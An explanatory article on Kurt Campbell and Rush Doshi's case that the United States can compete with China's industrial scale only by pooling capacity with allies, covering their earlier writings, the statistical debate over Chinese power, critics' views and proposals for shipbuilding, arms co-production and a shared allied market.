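# Rush Doshi and Kurt Campbell on competing with China through allied scale

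## The authors and their path from Asian order to allied scale

Allied scale is the capacity that the United States and its partners would have if they pooled their economic, technological and military capabilities. Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, put the idea forward in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They argue that China now exceeds the United States in industrial capacity and in a good deal of technology, and that the United States can match it only together with its allies. Four years earlier, they had published a plan for Asia in the same journal. That plan also relied on allies, but mostly to help protect a regional order, and it did not call for them to help the United States build its own ships.

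### Two careers

Campbell was Assistant Secretary of State for East Asian and Pacific Affairs from 2009 to 2013 and later headed The Asia Group, an advisory firm he founded, according to the Aspen Security Forum's profile *Kurt Campbell*. Under President Biden he became the first Indo-Pacific coordinator at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, and in February 2024 he became Deputy Secretary of State. He has since returned to The Asia Group as chairman.

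ICAS's tracker entry *Rush Doshi* lists Doshi as Campbell's former special adviser at the firm. He then studied Chinese strategy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, before joining the NSC in 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Rush Doshi* credits him with drafting the administration's China strategy. For five months in 2021 he coordinated the talks that launched AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. He left government in 2024 and directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council and teaches at Georgetown University.

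When Campbell and Doshi judge the Biden administration's work with allies, they are partly judging their own. Their verdict, that the administration took good first steps and the United States should now go much further, is a comfortable one for former officials. But they also saw from inside the government how parts of the American bureaucracy resisted sharing technology with allies, and they say so bluntly.

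### Doshi's reading of Chinese strategy

Doshi's book *The Long Game* came out in 2021, when he was already in government and could not discuss it in public. In it, he argues that since 1989 China has followed a grand strategy to displace the United States as the leading power, first in Asia and then worldwide. He defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how to reach its aims, which the state must act on deliberately by coordinating its military, economic and political tools. He thinks most great powers never manage this.

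Doshi argues in the book that a dominant power controls other states by forcing them, rewarding them, and persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising power that wants to take its place without a war must first weaken those controls, which Doshi calls blunting. It can then build its own controls over its neighbours, and only after that try to blunt and build globally. He dates China's blunting phase from 1989 to 2008, its regional building phase from 2008 to 2016, and its global expansion from 2016 onwards. In his account, China moves from one phase to the next when the Communist Party's perception of American power changes. The Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look threatening, so China put off buying aircraft carriers and bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles to keep American vessels at a distance. China began to buy carriers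 after the 2008 financial crisis made the United States look weaker.

Doshi's evidence is mostly textual. He collected and digitised memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, from bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and from Chinese online sellers. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the podcast ChinaTalk, he put the total at five million words. The Party ranks its formulas, from "line" down to "guideline" and then "policy", and changes them by internal consensus, so a new formula lets a reader date a change of strategy. For example, Deng Xiaoping's guidance to hide capabilities and bide time gave way after 2008 to "actively accomplish something". Because officials write many things that they never carry out, Doshi also requires evidence of institutions able to coordinate a strategy and of conduct that fits it.

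Many specialists doubted that China had a grand strategy to displace the United States, and Doshi quotes some of them in his book. Wang Jisi of Peking University thought that no single strategy could cover all of China's national interests. The American scholar Michael Swaine wrote in 2018 that there was no conclusive evidence that China was trying to eject the United States from Asia. Campbell and Doshi's later case depends only partly on this dispute, because China would have the same steel mills and shipyards even if its aims were limited. Doshi's argument about those aims is the reason to worry about that industrial capacity.

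In 2021, before he and Campbell made the case for allied scale, Doshi recommended that the United States compete asymmetrically, spending less to frustrate Chinese projects than China spends to build them. He said it need not match China "dollar-for-dollar, ship-for-ship, or loan-for-loan".

### Decline as a choice

In December 2020, weeks before Biden took office, Campbell and Doshi published their first joint statement of the period, *The China Challenge Can Help America Avert Decline*. It argues against "declinism", the belief that the United States is sliding irreversibly from first place. They counted five waves of declinism: the Depression, the Soviet Sputnik satellite of 1957, the upheavals of the 1960s and 1970s, the fear of Japan and Germany in the 1980s, and the years since the 2008 crisis. They argued that each of the first four had ended in renewal, partly because the fear of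 decline pushed Americans to act. Competition with China might bring renewal again, they wrote, because it was one of the few issues that could get both parties to agree to spend money on science, industry and workers.

Two details of that essay look different in hindsight. Campbell and Doshi warned against treating rivals as "ten feet tall", and they listed China's ageing population and slowing growth among American advantages. They also mentioned allies only in passing, among the good things that American openness attracts.

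### The plan for Asian order

*How America Can Shore Up Asian Order* (2021) appeared a month later. Campbell and Doshi took their model from Henry Kissinger's doctoral dissertation on the settlement of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, published as *A World Restored*. In Kissinger's account, the British statesman Castlereagh attended to the balance of power, while his Austrian counterpart Metternich attended to legitimacy, meaning that the member states accepted the order as rightful. Campbell and Doshi credit this combination with a hundred years of calm, which overstates its success. Ngaire Woods (2025) writes in *Order Without America* that the arrangement held only until the Crimean War and the unifications of Germany and Italy disrupted it.

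Campbell and Doshi concluded that an Asian order needs a balance of power, legitimacy in the eyes of the region's states, and a coalition to defend both. They did not want a modern concert in which the United States and China would manage Asia between them. Asia already had what they called an "operating system", consisting of freedom of navigation, peaceful settlement of disputes, open trade, and American forces stationed in the region. China, which accounted for half of the region's economic output and half of its military spending, was wearing this system down by using that weight against its neighbours. President Trump had also weakened it by threatening to pull troops out of allied countries and skipping the region's meetings.

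To restore the balance of power, they advised the United States to stop fixating on military primacy and costly, vulnerable aircraft carriers. It should instead buy the kind of cheap weapons China had used to make American intervention risky, such as long-range conventional missiles, underwater drones and unmanned strike aircraft, and help Asian states acquire their own. It should also spread its forces across Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean so that it no longer depended entirely on a few bases in East Asia. *The Long Game* uses the same asymmetric logic, in which a defender who only has to make an attack unlikely to succeed does not need as many ships as the attacker.

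Campbell and Doshi argued that the order's legitimacy depended on both diplomacy and economics. Washington had to attend summits, stop "shaking down" allies, and keep the order profitable for its members. They endorsed a "managed decoupling" from China, meaning a planned and partial loosening of economic ties, and supported bringing sensitive industries back to the United States. They reassured the region that supply chains leaving China would often move to other Asian economies. Under their proposal, China would keep a place in the order, with membership in its main institutions and a predictable commercial environment so long as it followed the rules. If it broke them, the other members would design penalties together.

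The third need was a coalition, and they expected building one to be among the hardest tasks American diplomacy had faced in recent times. States tend to see the value of a common front only after the existing order has collapsed, and distant Europeans worry less about China than its neighbours do. In December 2020 China had just used some last-minute concessions to draw the European Union into a major investment agreement. Campbell and Doshi therefore recommended separate groupings for separate problems rather than a grand alliance for every purpose. They wanted an expanded Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) for military deterrence, work with Japan and India on infrastructure, and a body such as the proposed "D-10" of ten democracies. They wrote that the need for coalitions was most urgent in trade, technology, supply chains and standards, which is the closest the 2021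 essay comes to their 2025 argument.

### Whose order?

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published five responses by experts from or based in Southeast Asia, a region on which the plan relied heavily. In *There are many orders*, Evan Laksmana argued that there was no single operating system to repair. States in the region had long lived with several partial orders, he wrote, and had seen supposedly universal principles enforced selectively, including by the United States during the war on terror. He did not expect them to form a European-style balancing coalition, because states balance against threats more than against power, and China would have to become far more threatening to every Southeast Asian state before they all opposed it. He also wrote that asking the region's governments to decouple from China without offering a substitute would be "strategic malpractice", because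 many of them owe part of their standing at home to goods that China provides.

Hoang Thi Ha, in *How to forge regional coalitions*, observed that the principles Campbell and Doshi had chosen, including freedom of navigation, transparency and peaceful dispute resolution, all read as criticisms of China. Southeast Asian governments put sovereignty and non-interference first, and they would not join an exclusionary order led by Washington or Beijing. Hoang's most damaging point was that the United States was withdrawing from the trade networks that tie the region together, by bringing factories home and staying out of large trade agreements, while China was applying to join the main Pacific trade pact.

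Some of these objections are mistaken, since Campbell and Doshi had said plainly that the region's states did not want to choose sides and that excluding China was neither practical nor profitable. But their answer to the economic objection was weak. They predicted that supply chains would "often" move to neighboring countries. A government in Jakarta or Hanoi cannot plan around a forecast of what companies will do as it could around guaranteed access to the American market.

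Hoang's assessment proved right in the Biden administration's first year. In January 2022, Michael Green and Evan Medeiros, who had run Asia policy at the White House under George W. Bush and Barack Obama respectively, reviewed that year in *Can America Rebuild Its Power in Asia?* They praised the diplomacy, which had produced Quad meetings between heads of government, AUKUS, and a settlement with South Korea over the cost of American troops. They were unimpressed by the rest. On the Lowy Institute's index of power in Asia, the American score for diplomatic influence had risen from 74.9 to 90.4 out of 100, while the score for economic relationships had fallen from 61.7 to 51.1. The administration had no plan to rejoin the Pacific trade pact, and a global review of military deployments had added almost no forces to the region. Campbell and Doshi were both in office at the time, so Green and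 Medeiros were assessing the 2021 plan as much as Biden, and they found its material side weak.

### From order to capacity

The two authors returned to the material side in *Underestimating China*, their essay in the May/June 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. It opens with a complaint about net assessment, the practice of comparing one's own strengths and weaknesses with a rival's to guide strategy. They wrote that American opinion had swung from despair during the pandemic to a belief that an ageing, slowing China would never catch up. Doshi told Schneider that almost nobody in the US government does the comparison properly, because the intelligence agencies are allowed to assess the adversary but not their own country, and the Pentagon had closed the office that looked at both.

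The comparison depends heavily on how one measures an economy. At market exchange rates, China's economy is clearly smaller than that of the United States. But if the Chinese currency loses 15 per cent against the dollar, China's economy appears 15 per cent smaller even though its factories produce as much as before. Purchasing power parity (PPP) avoids this by adjusting for local prices, so that a soldier's wage counts for what it buys at home. By PPP, Campbell and Doshi put China's economy 25 per cent above that of the United States. Doshi had given the same figure in *The Long Game*, but he and Campbell drew a different conclusion from it.

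That conclusion depends on a distinction between size and scale. Size refers to dimensions such as population, territory and output. Scale is the ability to turn size into efficiency and productivity and so outcompete rivals, as when a manufacturer with a huge home market drives its unit costs below anyone else's. In their view, China has scale and the United States alone no longer does. Industrial Britain, which larger countries overtook after learning its methods, replaces Kissinger's Europe as their historical comparison.

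In 2021 Campbell and Doshi wanted the United States to help its partners arm themselves and to reassure them about trade, but in 2025 they wanted Japan and South Korea to help the United States build ships. They now call allies "providers of capacity", and they use the term "capacity-centric statecraft" for diplomacy in which ships, weapons, technology and investment flow to the United States as well as from it. The war in Ukraine probably explains part of the change. They read it as proof that the United States could not sustain a long conflict with China from its own production, and cheap denial weapons do not solve that problem if factories cannot replace them fast enough. In a version of the argument published in September 2025 (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), they treated allied scale as the true measure of American "primacy", a word they had earlier urged Washington to stop dwelling on.

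Doshi still recommends the ad hoc coalitions of the 2021 plan, and made them one of eight principles in a speech that the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarised in *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026). The 2025 essay has no counterpart to the 2021 passages on China's place in a shared order, and it replaces the earlier discussion of legitimacy with one of a common tariff or regulatory wall against Chinese goods. The countries whose output Doshi and Campbell add up in 2025 include no member of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, so the essay avoids Laksmana's and Hoang's objections mainly by leaving out their region.

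Campbell and Doshi know that the appeal to allies sounds familiar. Doshi told Schneider that people praise alliances like "apple pie and motherhood" without explaining why they are essential, and he would rather present allied scale as an insurance policy against a China that does not stumble. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, a 2026 restatement, he defines it as the ability to pool capability with partners across the economic, technological and military domains. He and Campbell distinguish scale from size, so the combined output of friendly countries does not yet amount to scale. They concede in the 2025 essay that unless someone coordinates the coalition's power, its advantages "will remain largely theoretical".

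## The historical and statistical case that China outscales the United States

Campbell and Doshi use British history to argue that larger industrial countries eventually overtake smaller ones. They use production statistics to argue that China has now overtaken the United States in the ways that matter for a long rivalry. The United States needs allied scale only if both claims are true.

### The British precedent

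Between 1870 and 1910, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half. In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Campbell and Doshi illustrate the fall with steel. British output doubled to 6.5 million tons, while German output grew fivefold to 12 million and American output sixfold to 23 million. Those multiples imply that each country started at between two and four million tons. British industry kept growing, but more slowly than industry in two countries with larger populations, resources and home markets.

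In Campbell and Doshi's account, the first country to industrialise can dominate for a time even if it is small, but size makes the difference once its methods spread and workers elsewhere become about as productive. A manufacturer has to pay for designs, machines and a plant before it sells anything, and a larger home market spreads those costs over more units. If a new car model costs $1 billion to develop, that comes to $1,000 per car for a firm that sells a million of them and $250 for a firm that sells four million. The bigger firm can undercut its rival in other countries, which reduces the rival's sales and raises its unit costs further. Large countries also have more engineers, depend less on trade and can field bigger armies.

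In 1883 the British historian John Robert Seeley warned that Russia and the United States would surpass the European powers, much as the large states of the sixteenth century had surpassed Florence. He and others wanted a "Greater Britain" that would bind the country more tightly to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa. London pursued the idea late and inconsistently, and the colonies moved toward independence. Doshi told Schneider that the United States is better placed because its allies are capable, sovereign countries, while Britain was trying to unite with colonies.

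This argument relies heavily on one case. Seeley was right about the United States, but Russia's size did not save the Soviet Union. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, gives more counterexamples in *The Strange Triumph of a Broken America* (2025). China had the world's largest population and economy in the nineteenth century, and Russia was the largest power in Europe, but smaller and more efficient powers such as Britain and Japan beat them both. The Soviet Union employed nearly twice as many scientists and engineers as the United States, but in the 1980s it made a few thousand computers a year while American firms made millions. Beckley also has a different explanation for why the United States overtook Britain. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he argues that the Americans applied the steam engine more widely than the British did, in factories, railways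 and farming.

Campbell and Doshi can accept all of these cases, because they say only that larger countries win once productivity has levelled out. Their argument then depends heavily on whether Chinese productivity is catching up, and by their own figures it has a long way to go. China has four times as many people as the United States and, by purchasing power, an economy about 25 per cent larger, so it produces a little under a third as much per person. Campbell and Doshi also list stagnating productivity among China's problems. Chinese battery and car plants may well be as efficient as any in the world while much of the country lags behind, and in a war those plants would matter more than the rest of the economy. We can't learn much from the British precedent about a country that catches up only in parts of its economy.

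Henry O'Connor and Nick Zeller of the Carter Center object to the steel comparison itself in *Biden's Bloc Party is Over* (2025). They write that Campbell and Doshi barely mention colonialism and overlook how rich economies move on to more refined products. They say the United States was happy to let Japan put tariffs on American cars as long as American companies could sell Japan the equipment to make its own. Doshi answers that engineers learn things on the factory floor that they can't learn elsewhere, and that the United States led the world in manufacturing before it led in science. On this view, a country that gives up manufacturing may later lose the refined products too. That seems somewhat plausible, but the British case can't settle it, and the claim about China has to rest on present-day figures.

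### What China produces

In the two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its share of world manufacturing rose from about 6 per cent to 30 per cent, while the American share halved to roughly 15 per cent. Britain's share had taken forty years to halve. China makes 20 times as much cement as the United States, 13 times as much steel and three times as many cars, and generates twice as much electricity. It builds about half of the world's ships, more than two-thirds of its electric vehicles and more than three-quarters of its batteries. It also produces about 90 per cent of the world's solar panels and refined rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics). Chinese factories installed half of the world's new industrial robots in 2023, seven times as many as American factories did.

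Campbell and Doshi also argue that China has become an innovator, with more active patents than the United States and more of the most-cited scientific papers each year. Doshi was more cautious with Schneider. He granted that there is some manipulation in these statistics and guessed that the two countries are "probably about even", but that China will be well ahead in ten years. The essay also cites a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which placed China near the leading edge or better in six of ten advanced industries. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of Doshi's 2026 speech gives this finding without the word "near".

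Several other figures change from text to text. The table compares them across the essay, the interview, the newspaper article that The Salt Lake Tribune republished in September 2025, and Doshi's 2026 speech and written restatement.

| China compared with the United States | Essay, 2025 | Interview, 2025 | Newspaper article, 2025 | Speech and restatement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding capacity | 200 times | About 200 times; three times for warships | More than 230 times | Roughly 500 times (speech) |
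| Shares of world manufacturing in 2030 | 45 and 11 per cent | About 40 and 11 per cent | Not given | Not given |
| Economy by purchasing power | 25 per cent larger | 30 per cent larger | Nearly 30 per cent larger | 25 to 30 per cent larger |
| Manufacturing or industrial capacity | Twice | Not given | Twice | Two to three times |

The shipbuilding ratio varies most. The figure of 230 matches a US Office of Naval Intelligence estimate that became public in 2023, which put the capacity of Chinese yards at about 23 million tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000. The United States builds so few commercial ships that a tiny change in the American number greatly changes the ratio. The ratio of three for warships is a better guide to how fast the two navies can grow in peacetime. In a long war, though, China could use its commercial yards to repair and replace naval vessels, and the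 United States would have few such yards.

The 2030 figures come from a United Nations projection. Doshi told Schneider that China's share would be "about 40%", but this is probably a slip, because he also said it would be four times the American share, which fits 45 per cent better. The claim that China outproduces the next nine countries combined also changes between sources. In the 2025 essay, it refers to the output of goods adjusted for local prices, by which China produces three times as much as the United States. In his 2026 restatement, Doshi applies it to manufacturing capacity, which he puts at twice the American level.

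China is ahead of the United States even on the lowest of these figures. But a ratio of 500 is a poor basis for planning, and Doshi and Campbell would do better to use the warship figure whenever they discuss the naval balance.

Doshi and Campbell expect China's industry to add 65 vessels to its navy in five years, bringing it to about 435, against roughly 300 for the United States. A decade ago, the Chinese navy had a tenth as many vertical launch cells (the tubes from which warships fire missiles) as the American navy, and they think it will probably have more by 2027. They concede that China still lags in aviation, though it can now build its own jet engines and more than 100 fourth-generation combat aircraft a year.

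### Two measures of an economy

At market exchange rates, the size of China's economy depends on the price of the yuan. Suppose China produces goods and services worth 126 trillion yuan in a year, and a dollar costs seven yuan. China's economy is then worth $18 trillion, the figure Campbell and Doshi use for market rates. If the yuan loses 15 per cent of its value in dollars, the same output is worth only $15.3 trillion. They write that the currency had fallen by about that much from its peak three years earlier, so some of China's apparent decline reflected only the weaker yuan.

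Campbell and Doshi put China's economy at about $30 trillion and the United States' at $24 trillion by purchasing power parity (PPP), and they say China overtook the United States on this measure about ten years ago. China's economy is $18 trillion at market exchange rates, which implies that prices in China are about 60 per cent of those in the United States. A Chinese shipyard pays its welders and buys its steel at Chinese prices, so PPP is the better measure of how many ships, roads or soldiers the state can afford at home.

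Market exchange rates are a better measure of what China can buy abroad. Beckley calls current dollars the clearest gauge of purchasing power in international markets, and they show how much imported oil, foreign technology or influence through overseas lending a country can pay for. At these rates the American lead has widened since 2021, the Munich Security Conference reports, and American output per person is almost six times China's. Economists calculate PPP from the prices of ordinary goods and services, so low prices for services such as haircuts make China's economy look larger, even though they don't make it easier to build a submarine. Campbell and Doshi call the method imperfect, but their argument doesn't depend on it because they can count steel and ships directly.

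### Has China peaked?

Beckley denies that China is catching up at all. The United States accounts for 26 per cent of world output, as it did in the early 1990s, and he believes that "current trends are solidifying a unipolar world". American firms earn more than half of the world's high-tech profits, compared with 6 per cent for Chinese firms. In his view, China's most impressive industries are too small to offset weakness elsewhere in the economy. Electric vehicles and renewable energy make up 3.5 per cent of the Chinese economy, compared with about 30 per cent for property and construction, whose slump has erased $18 trillion of household wealth since 2021. The electric vehicle industry has also received $231 billion in subsidies since 2009.

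But Beckley agrees with Campbell and Doshi that China makes weapons faster. By his account, Chinese factories produce ships, planes and missiles for the military at five to six times the American rate. In a war with China, American forces would use up their munitions within weeks, and industry would need years to replace them. He blames underinvestment. The United States spends 2.7 per cent of its output on defence, down from between 6 and 10 per cent during the Cold War. If he is right, the country could fix most of the problem by spending more of its own money. Campbell and Doshi think it no longer has the factories and skilled workers to spend that money on. This seems to me their most important disagreement with Beckley, and comparing GDP does little to resolve it.

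Stephen Brooks, a professor at Dartmouth, and Ben Vagle, a former Treasury official, ask whether China or the United States would suffer more if trade stopped. In his undergraduate thesis, Vagle found that a conflict would do 5 to 11 times as much economic damage to China as to the United States, he recalls in Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025). He and Brooks expanded the thesis into a book, *Command of Commerce*. They argue that the most profitable and sophisticated companies are mostly American or Western, and that China's export industry depends on their investment, according to Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy*.

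China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 are an awkward case for Brooks and Vagle, because Washington backed down. Doshi treats the episode as a turning point, the first time a country had used export controls to force open a market. Brooks and Vagle consider it an exception. They told the Concord Monitor that China has this kind of leverage only when it controls nearly all of a product, buyers have no good substitute, and it can do serious harm without hurting itself. Few products meet all three conditions, though the two or three that do can evidently be enough to make Washington yield.

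Brooks and Vagle's work also supports Campbell and Doshi more than their disagreement suggests. In a Lawfare discussion, *Steve Brooks and Ben Vagle on U.S.-China Economic Competition* (2025), they describe an economic cutoff of China by American allies as well as the United States, so the United States would have this leverage only with its allies' help. A large fall in GDP would not immediately stop China from making missiles, so their estimate of that fall is more useful for judging threats of sanctions than for judging a war.

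Jude Blanchette and Ryan Hass write of America's "vital edge" in *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself* (2025), but they agree with Campbell and Doshi that China leads in batteries and weapons production. They attribute that lead to focus and a willingness to tolerate enormous waste, and they doubt that the foundations of China's strength are sound. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about half of China's property developers were close to insolvency, and more than 70 per cent of household wealth is in property. Blanchette and Hass also warn that Americans habitually overestimate rivals. Fear of a mostly imaginary Soviet lead in missiles produced useful spending on research, but exaggerated fears also helped lead the country into Vietnam and Iraq.

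The harshest economic assessment is *China's Moment of Weakness* (2026), in which the Rhodium Group, a research firm, argues that Beijing's tools for generating growth are "fundamentally broken". After years of unproductive investment and trillions of dollars of bad debt, the government can no longer raise demand at home, so factories sell their surplus abroad at lower prices. On this view, China's record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025 is a symptom of weakness. China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 per cent in 2021 and has fallen to 16.7 per cent on official data, though the true figure is probably nearer 15. Rhodium sees virtually no chance of China becoming the largest economy and expects it to struggle to keep modernising its military.

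Exchange rates probably account for much of that fall in share, but Rhodium's point about demand doesn't depend on them. Nor does that point refute Campbell and Doshi, because a German or American carmaker loses the same sales to cheap Chinese cars whether China exports them from strength or from desperation. If Rhodium is right, China's capacity is less durable than Campbell and Doshi think, and China is more vulnerable to countries that close their markets. Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official under Biden, wants to act on such weaknesses. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026), he complains that the United States was not ready to exploit the anxieties of China's leaders, and he calls the usual mix of military strength, investment at home and coalitions insufficient.

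Other analysts still expect China to gain. In *China May Economically Surpass the United States in the Next Decade* (2026), Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute already regards China as a peer economic power. Brookings' *An America adrift risks falling behind China* describes China as "steadily accruing advantages" while it works on many of its own problems.

### Debt, ageing and time

Campbell and Doshi reply to pessimists about China that a country can slow down economically while becoming more dangerous strategically. They put the combined debt of Chinese households, companies and government at 300 per cent of GDP and call American, British, Japanese and Indian levels similar, but Beckley's figure for the United States is noticeably lower, at 255 per cent. In 2026 Doshi changed the wording to say that China's debt is "not too much higher". He also told Schneider that it matters who holds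 the debt and what kind it is, which bears on Rhodium's concern about bad loans.

Doshi and Campbell argue that the housing slump partly helps China. Banks that used to lend to developers now lend to manufacturers, which makes Chinese industry more competitive, although Doshi concedes that a tremendous amount of the capital is wasted. They also argue that American companies try to maximise profits, while many Chinese ones will run losses for years to win market share and drive competitors out of business. Low Chinese profits are therefore weak evidence that China is losing, at least while the state and the banks can keep funding the losses.

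Doshi and Campbell point out that the number of Chinese children under 15 rose by more than 30 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, as the grandchildren of the Mao-era baby boom were born. They expect China's ratio of dependants to workers to stay below Japan's current level until 2050, and they think robots will fill some of the gaps in labour. Beckley projects that China's population aged 25 to 49 will fall by 74 per cent by the end of the century. Both forecasts could be correct, since they cover different periods.

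Much therefore depends on which period matters, and Campbell and Doshi are vague about it. Their essay refers to the "medium term". Doshi told Schneider in 2025 that ageing would do no strategic harm for another twenty years or so, but in 2026 he wrote that it might have no significant impact for ten to fifteen. The shorter estimate is awkward for them because building shipyards and training welders takes years, and a programme that needs a decade to produce results might do so just as China's advantage begins to shrink. It would still help in the dangerous years before then, but only if the United States and its allies start soon.

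Doshi is least confident about politics. He told Schneider that if China fails this century, the most likely cause is a botched succession to Xi Jinping. Deng Xiaoping arranged more than twenty years of successions in advance, and nobody has done so since.

### Capability without intent

Some critics accept most of the production figures but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Joseph Solis-Mullen, in the Libertarian Institute's *Manufacturing a Menace* (2025), accuses Campbell and Doshi of inflating the threat. He writes that China does not export revolution or build military bases around the globe, and that its foreign policy is mostly reactive and regional. He also notes that both men have worked at think tanks that take money from weapons manufacturers. Readers should know that, but it doesn't affect the production figures. His better argument is that an economy full of inefficiencies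 is poorly placed for global dominance, though China doesn't need global dominance to win a war near its own coast.

Andrew Scobell and Kai He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, offer a more careful critique. They call the 2025 essay a "timely corrective" to American hubris and agree that the United States needs its allies, but they object that writers on every side of the debate measure what China can do and then assume the worst about what it wants. They read Chinese official documents as the work of a government preoccupied with staying in power. A national security white paper of May 2025, for example, describes preserving the Communist Party's rule as the most fundamental task.

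Scobell and He use the tariff war as an example of Washington underestimating China's resolve. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125 per cent, expecting China to give in because its economy depends on exports. China retaliated because its leaders could not risk looking weak in front of their own public, and by the end of October the two governments had agreed a truce. They think Washington makes the opposite mistake over Taiwan, treating a military build-up as proof of a coming invasion when Beijing would prefer to win by pressure short of war. In a shorter version, *Half right, all wrong*, they add that stronger deterrence can reinforce Beijing's belief that the United States is hostile.

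The critics are right that the essay has little on Chinese aims. The charge is less fair to Doshi, who spent years reading Party texts for *The Long Game* and concluded that China does intend to displace the United States. He and his critics rely on the same kind of evidence and disagree about what it means. Capability and intent are also hard to separate neatly in the tariff war, since China's resolve would have mattered less without its hold on rare earths.

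Chinese scholars tend to describe their country as the one under threat. Scobell and He quote Wang Jisi, who writes that Chinese elites see the United States as a "sinister challenge" to the Party's authority, and Yan Xuetong, who expects China's military to remain a force for deterrence, not expansion. Chinese strategists are again debating whether American hegemony is decaying irreversibly (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to the same account, American leadership in AI should bring a large economic dividend, though there has been no giant leap in productivity yet. If Doshi is right that Beijing becomes more assertive when it thinks the United States is weakening, the outcome of that debate could affect Chinese policy as much as any production figure.

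## Pooling allied capacity: totals, proposals and the record so far

In their 2025 essay, Campbell and Doshi compare China with the combined capacity of Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. This coalition has an economy of $60 trillion at market exchange rates, against $18 trillion for China, and is more than twice as large by purchasing power. It accounts for about half of world manufacturing, against about a third for China, and spends $1.5 trillion a year on defence, roughly twice as much as China. China is now the largest trading partner of 120 states, but the coalition, if counted as one trader, would take its place almost everywhere. Doshi told Schneider that the only exception might be North Korea.

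### What the totals depend on

The 2025 list leaves out Britain and Taiwan, although Britain belongs to AUKUS and Doshi and Campbell want Taiwanese companies to build semiconductor plants in the United States. Doshi added both in his 2026 restatement but still put the coalition at "roughly half" of world manufacturing. These round numbers are precise enough to show that the coalition is bigger than China, but not how much bigger.

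The United States makes about 15 per cent of the world's manufactures and the whole coalition makes 50 per cent, so the other members supply about 70 per cent of the coalition's output. Campbell and Doshi say that Europe's share is larger than the American one. Without the European Union, the coalition's share would fall below 35 per cent, about level with China's. India makes only around 3 per cent, so if only India stayed out, the coalition would still make 47 per cent. If both stayed out, the coalition would probably be slightly behind China. Europe is therefore the one ally essential to this total, even though most of Campbell and Doshi's military proposals concern Asia. India matters more for its population, its location and what it might produce later.

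The United Nations projection that Campbell and Doshi use to show American decline also implies that China would outproduce their whole coalition by 2030. If China's share rises to 45 per cent, everyone else will have 55 per cent. Countries outside both camps now make about 17 per cent. If they kept that share, the coalition's share would drop to 38 per cent, and if all of China's competitors lost ground in proportion, it would drop to 41 per cent. Campbell and Doshi don't mention this, but it may be the best argument for their economic proposals, which aim to stop Chinese exporters from taking the share the coalition would lose.

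The defence total differs because the United States alone accounts for well over half of it. Doshi told Schneider that the comparison holds even with high estimates of Chinese spending, but those estimates are not public, so readers cannot check his claim. European governments also spend much of their defence budgets on deterring Russia, and few of those forces would be available in the Pacific.

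### Capacity in both directions

In its Cold War alliances, the United States supplied protection, and its allies supplied bases, political support and occasionally a specialised capability. Under capacity-centric statecraft, allies would also contribute factories, capital and skills, and the United States would also share closely held technology.

Shipbuilding is Campbell and Doshi's main example. They say that Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders are two to three times as productive as American ones, and Doshi told Schneider that the figure per worker was three to five. In a joint venture, the Asian partner would bring money and its methods of running a yard to an American site, where American workers would learn those methods on the job. Patrick Cronin and David Glick go further in *The United States Can't Deter China Without Allied Shipyards*, published in March 2026. They write that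 the Trump administration's Maritime Action Plan rightly backs cooperation with both countries but treats it as a stopgap until American yards recover. They would make allied yards a permanent part of the system, able to increase production in a crisis and repair ships across the region during a war. The coalition would want yards in both South Korea and the United States, because South Korean yards can build ships now but are much closer to China's missiles, while American yards need years of investment first.

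Campbell and Doshi borrow the historian Arthur Herman's phrase "Arsenal of Democracies" for a network of companies in several countries that develop and make arms together. European missile makers would partner with American companies, and Japanese or Taiwanese firms would make older types of microchip in the United States. If two countries make the same missile, either can resupply the other's forces. Campbell and Doshi also want the United States to help Asian allies obtain enough anti-ship missiles, and to help India fortify the Andaman Islands, near the western approach to the Strait of Malacca. They blame the slow pace of such transfers on the State Department, which worries about weapons spreading, and the Defense Department, which fears losing its technical edge.

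Other countries would share some of this capacity directly with each other. South Korea could help Europe rearm, France could help India with nuclear submarines, and Norway and Sweden could sell missiles to Indonesia and Thailand. Campbell and Doshi also propose joint missile battalions with Asian allies and a greater say for allies in nuclear planning. They would let regional powers take the lead on security, with Australia responsible for the Pacific islands, India for South Asia, Vietnam for mainland Southeast Asia and Nigeria for Africa. In a South Asian crisis, the United States would defer to India's judgement. That would be a significant concession, and India's smaller neighbours might not welcome it.

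### A shared market

Campbell and Doshi argue that the United States would fail if it protected only its own market. An American carmaker that sells a million cars at home and a million in allied countries can spread a $1 billion development cost over two million cars, or $500 per car. If Chinese rivals take its customers in allied countries, that cost doubles to $1,000 per car, even if an American tariff keeps every Chinese car out of the United States. A barrier around the whole coalition would also protect the carmaker's sales in allied countries from Chinese rivals. Toyota and Hyundai would still compete for those sales, but production would stay within the coalition.

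The barrier could begin with coordinated tariffs, but the authors prefer regulation because companies can get around tariffs fairly easily. In an autumn 2025 podcast interview, CFR's *The China Reckoning, With Rush Doshi*, Doshi described one workaround, in which Chinese manufacturers open plants abroad that only assemble Chinese parts, much as a customer assembles IKEA furniture. A tariff on cars from China can miss a car assembled in a third country, while a rule about the origin of its software or components can catch it. The Biden administration used such a rule against internet-connected Chinese vehicles, and the authors think partners could adopt similar ones quickly.

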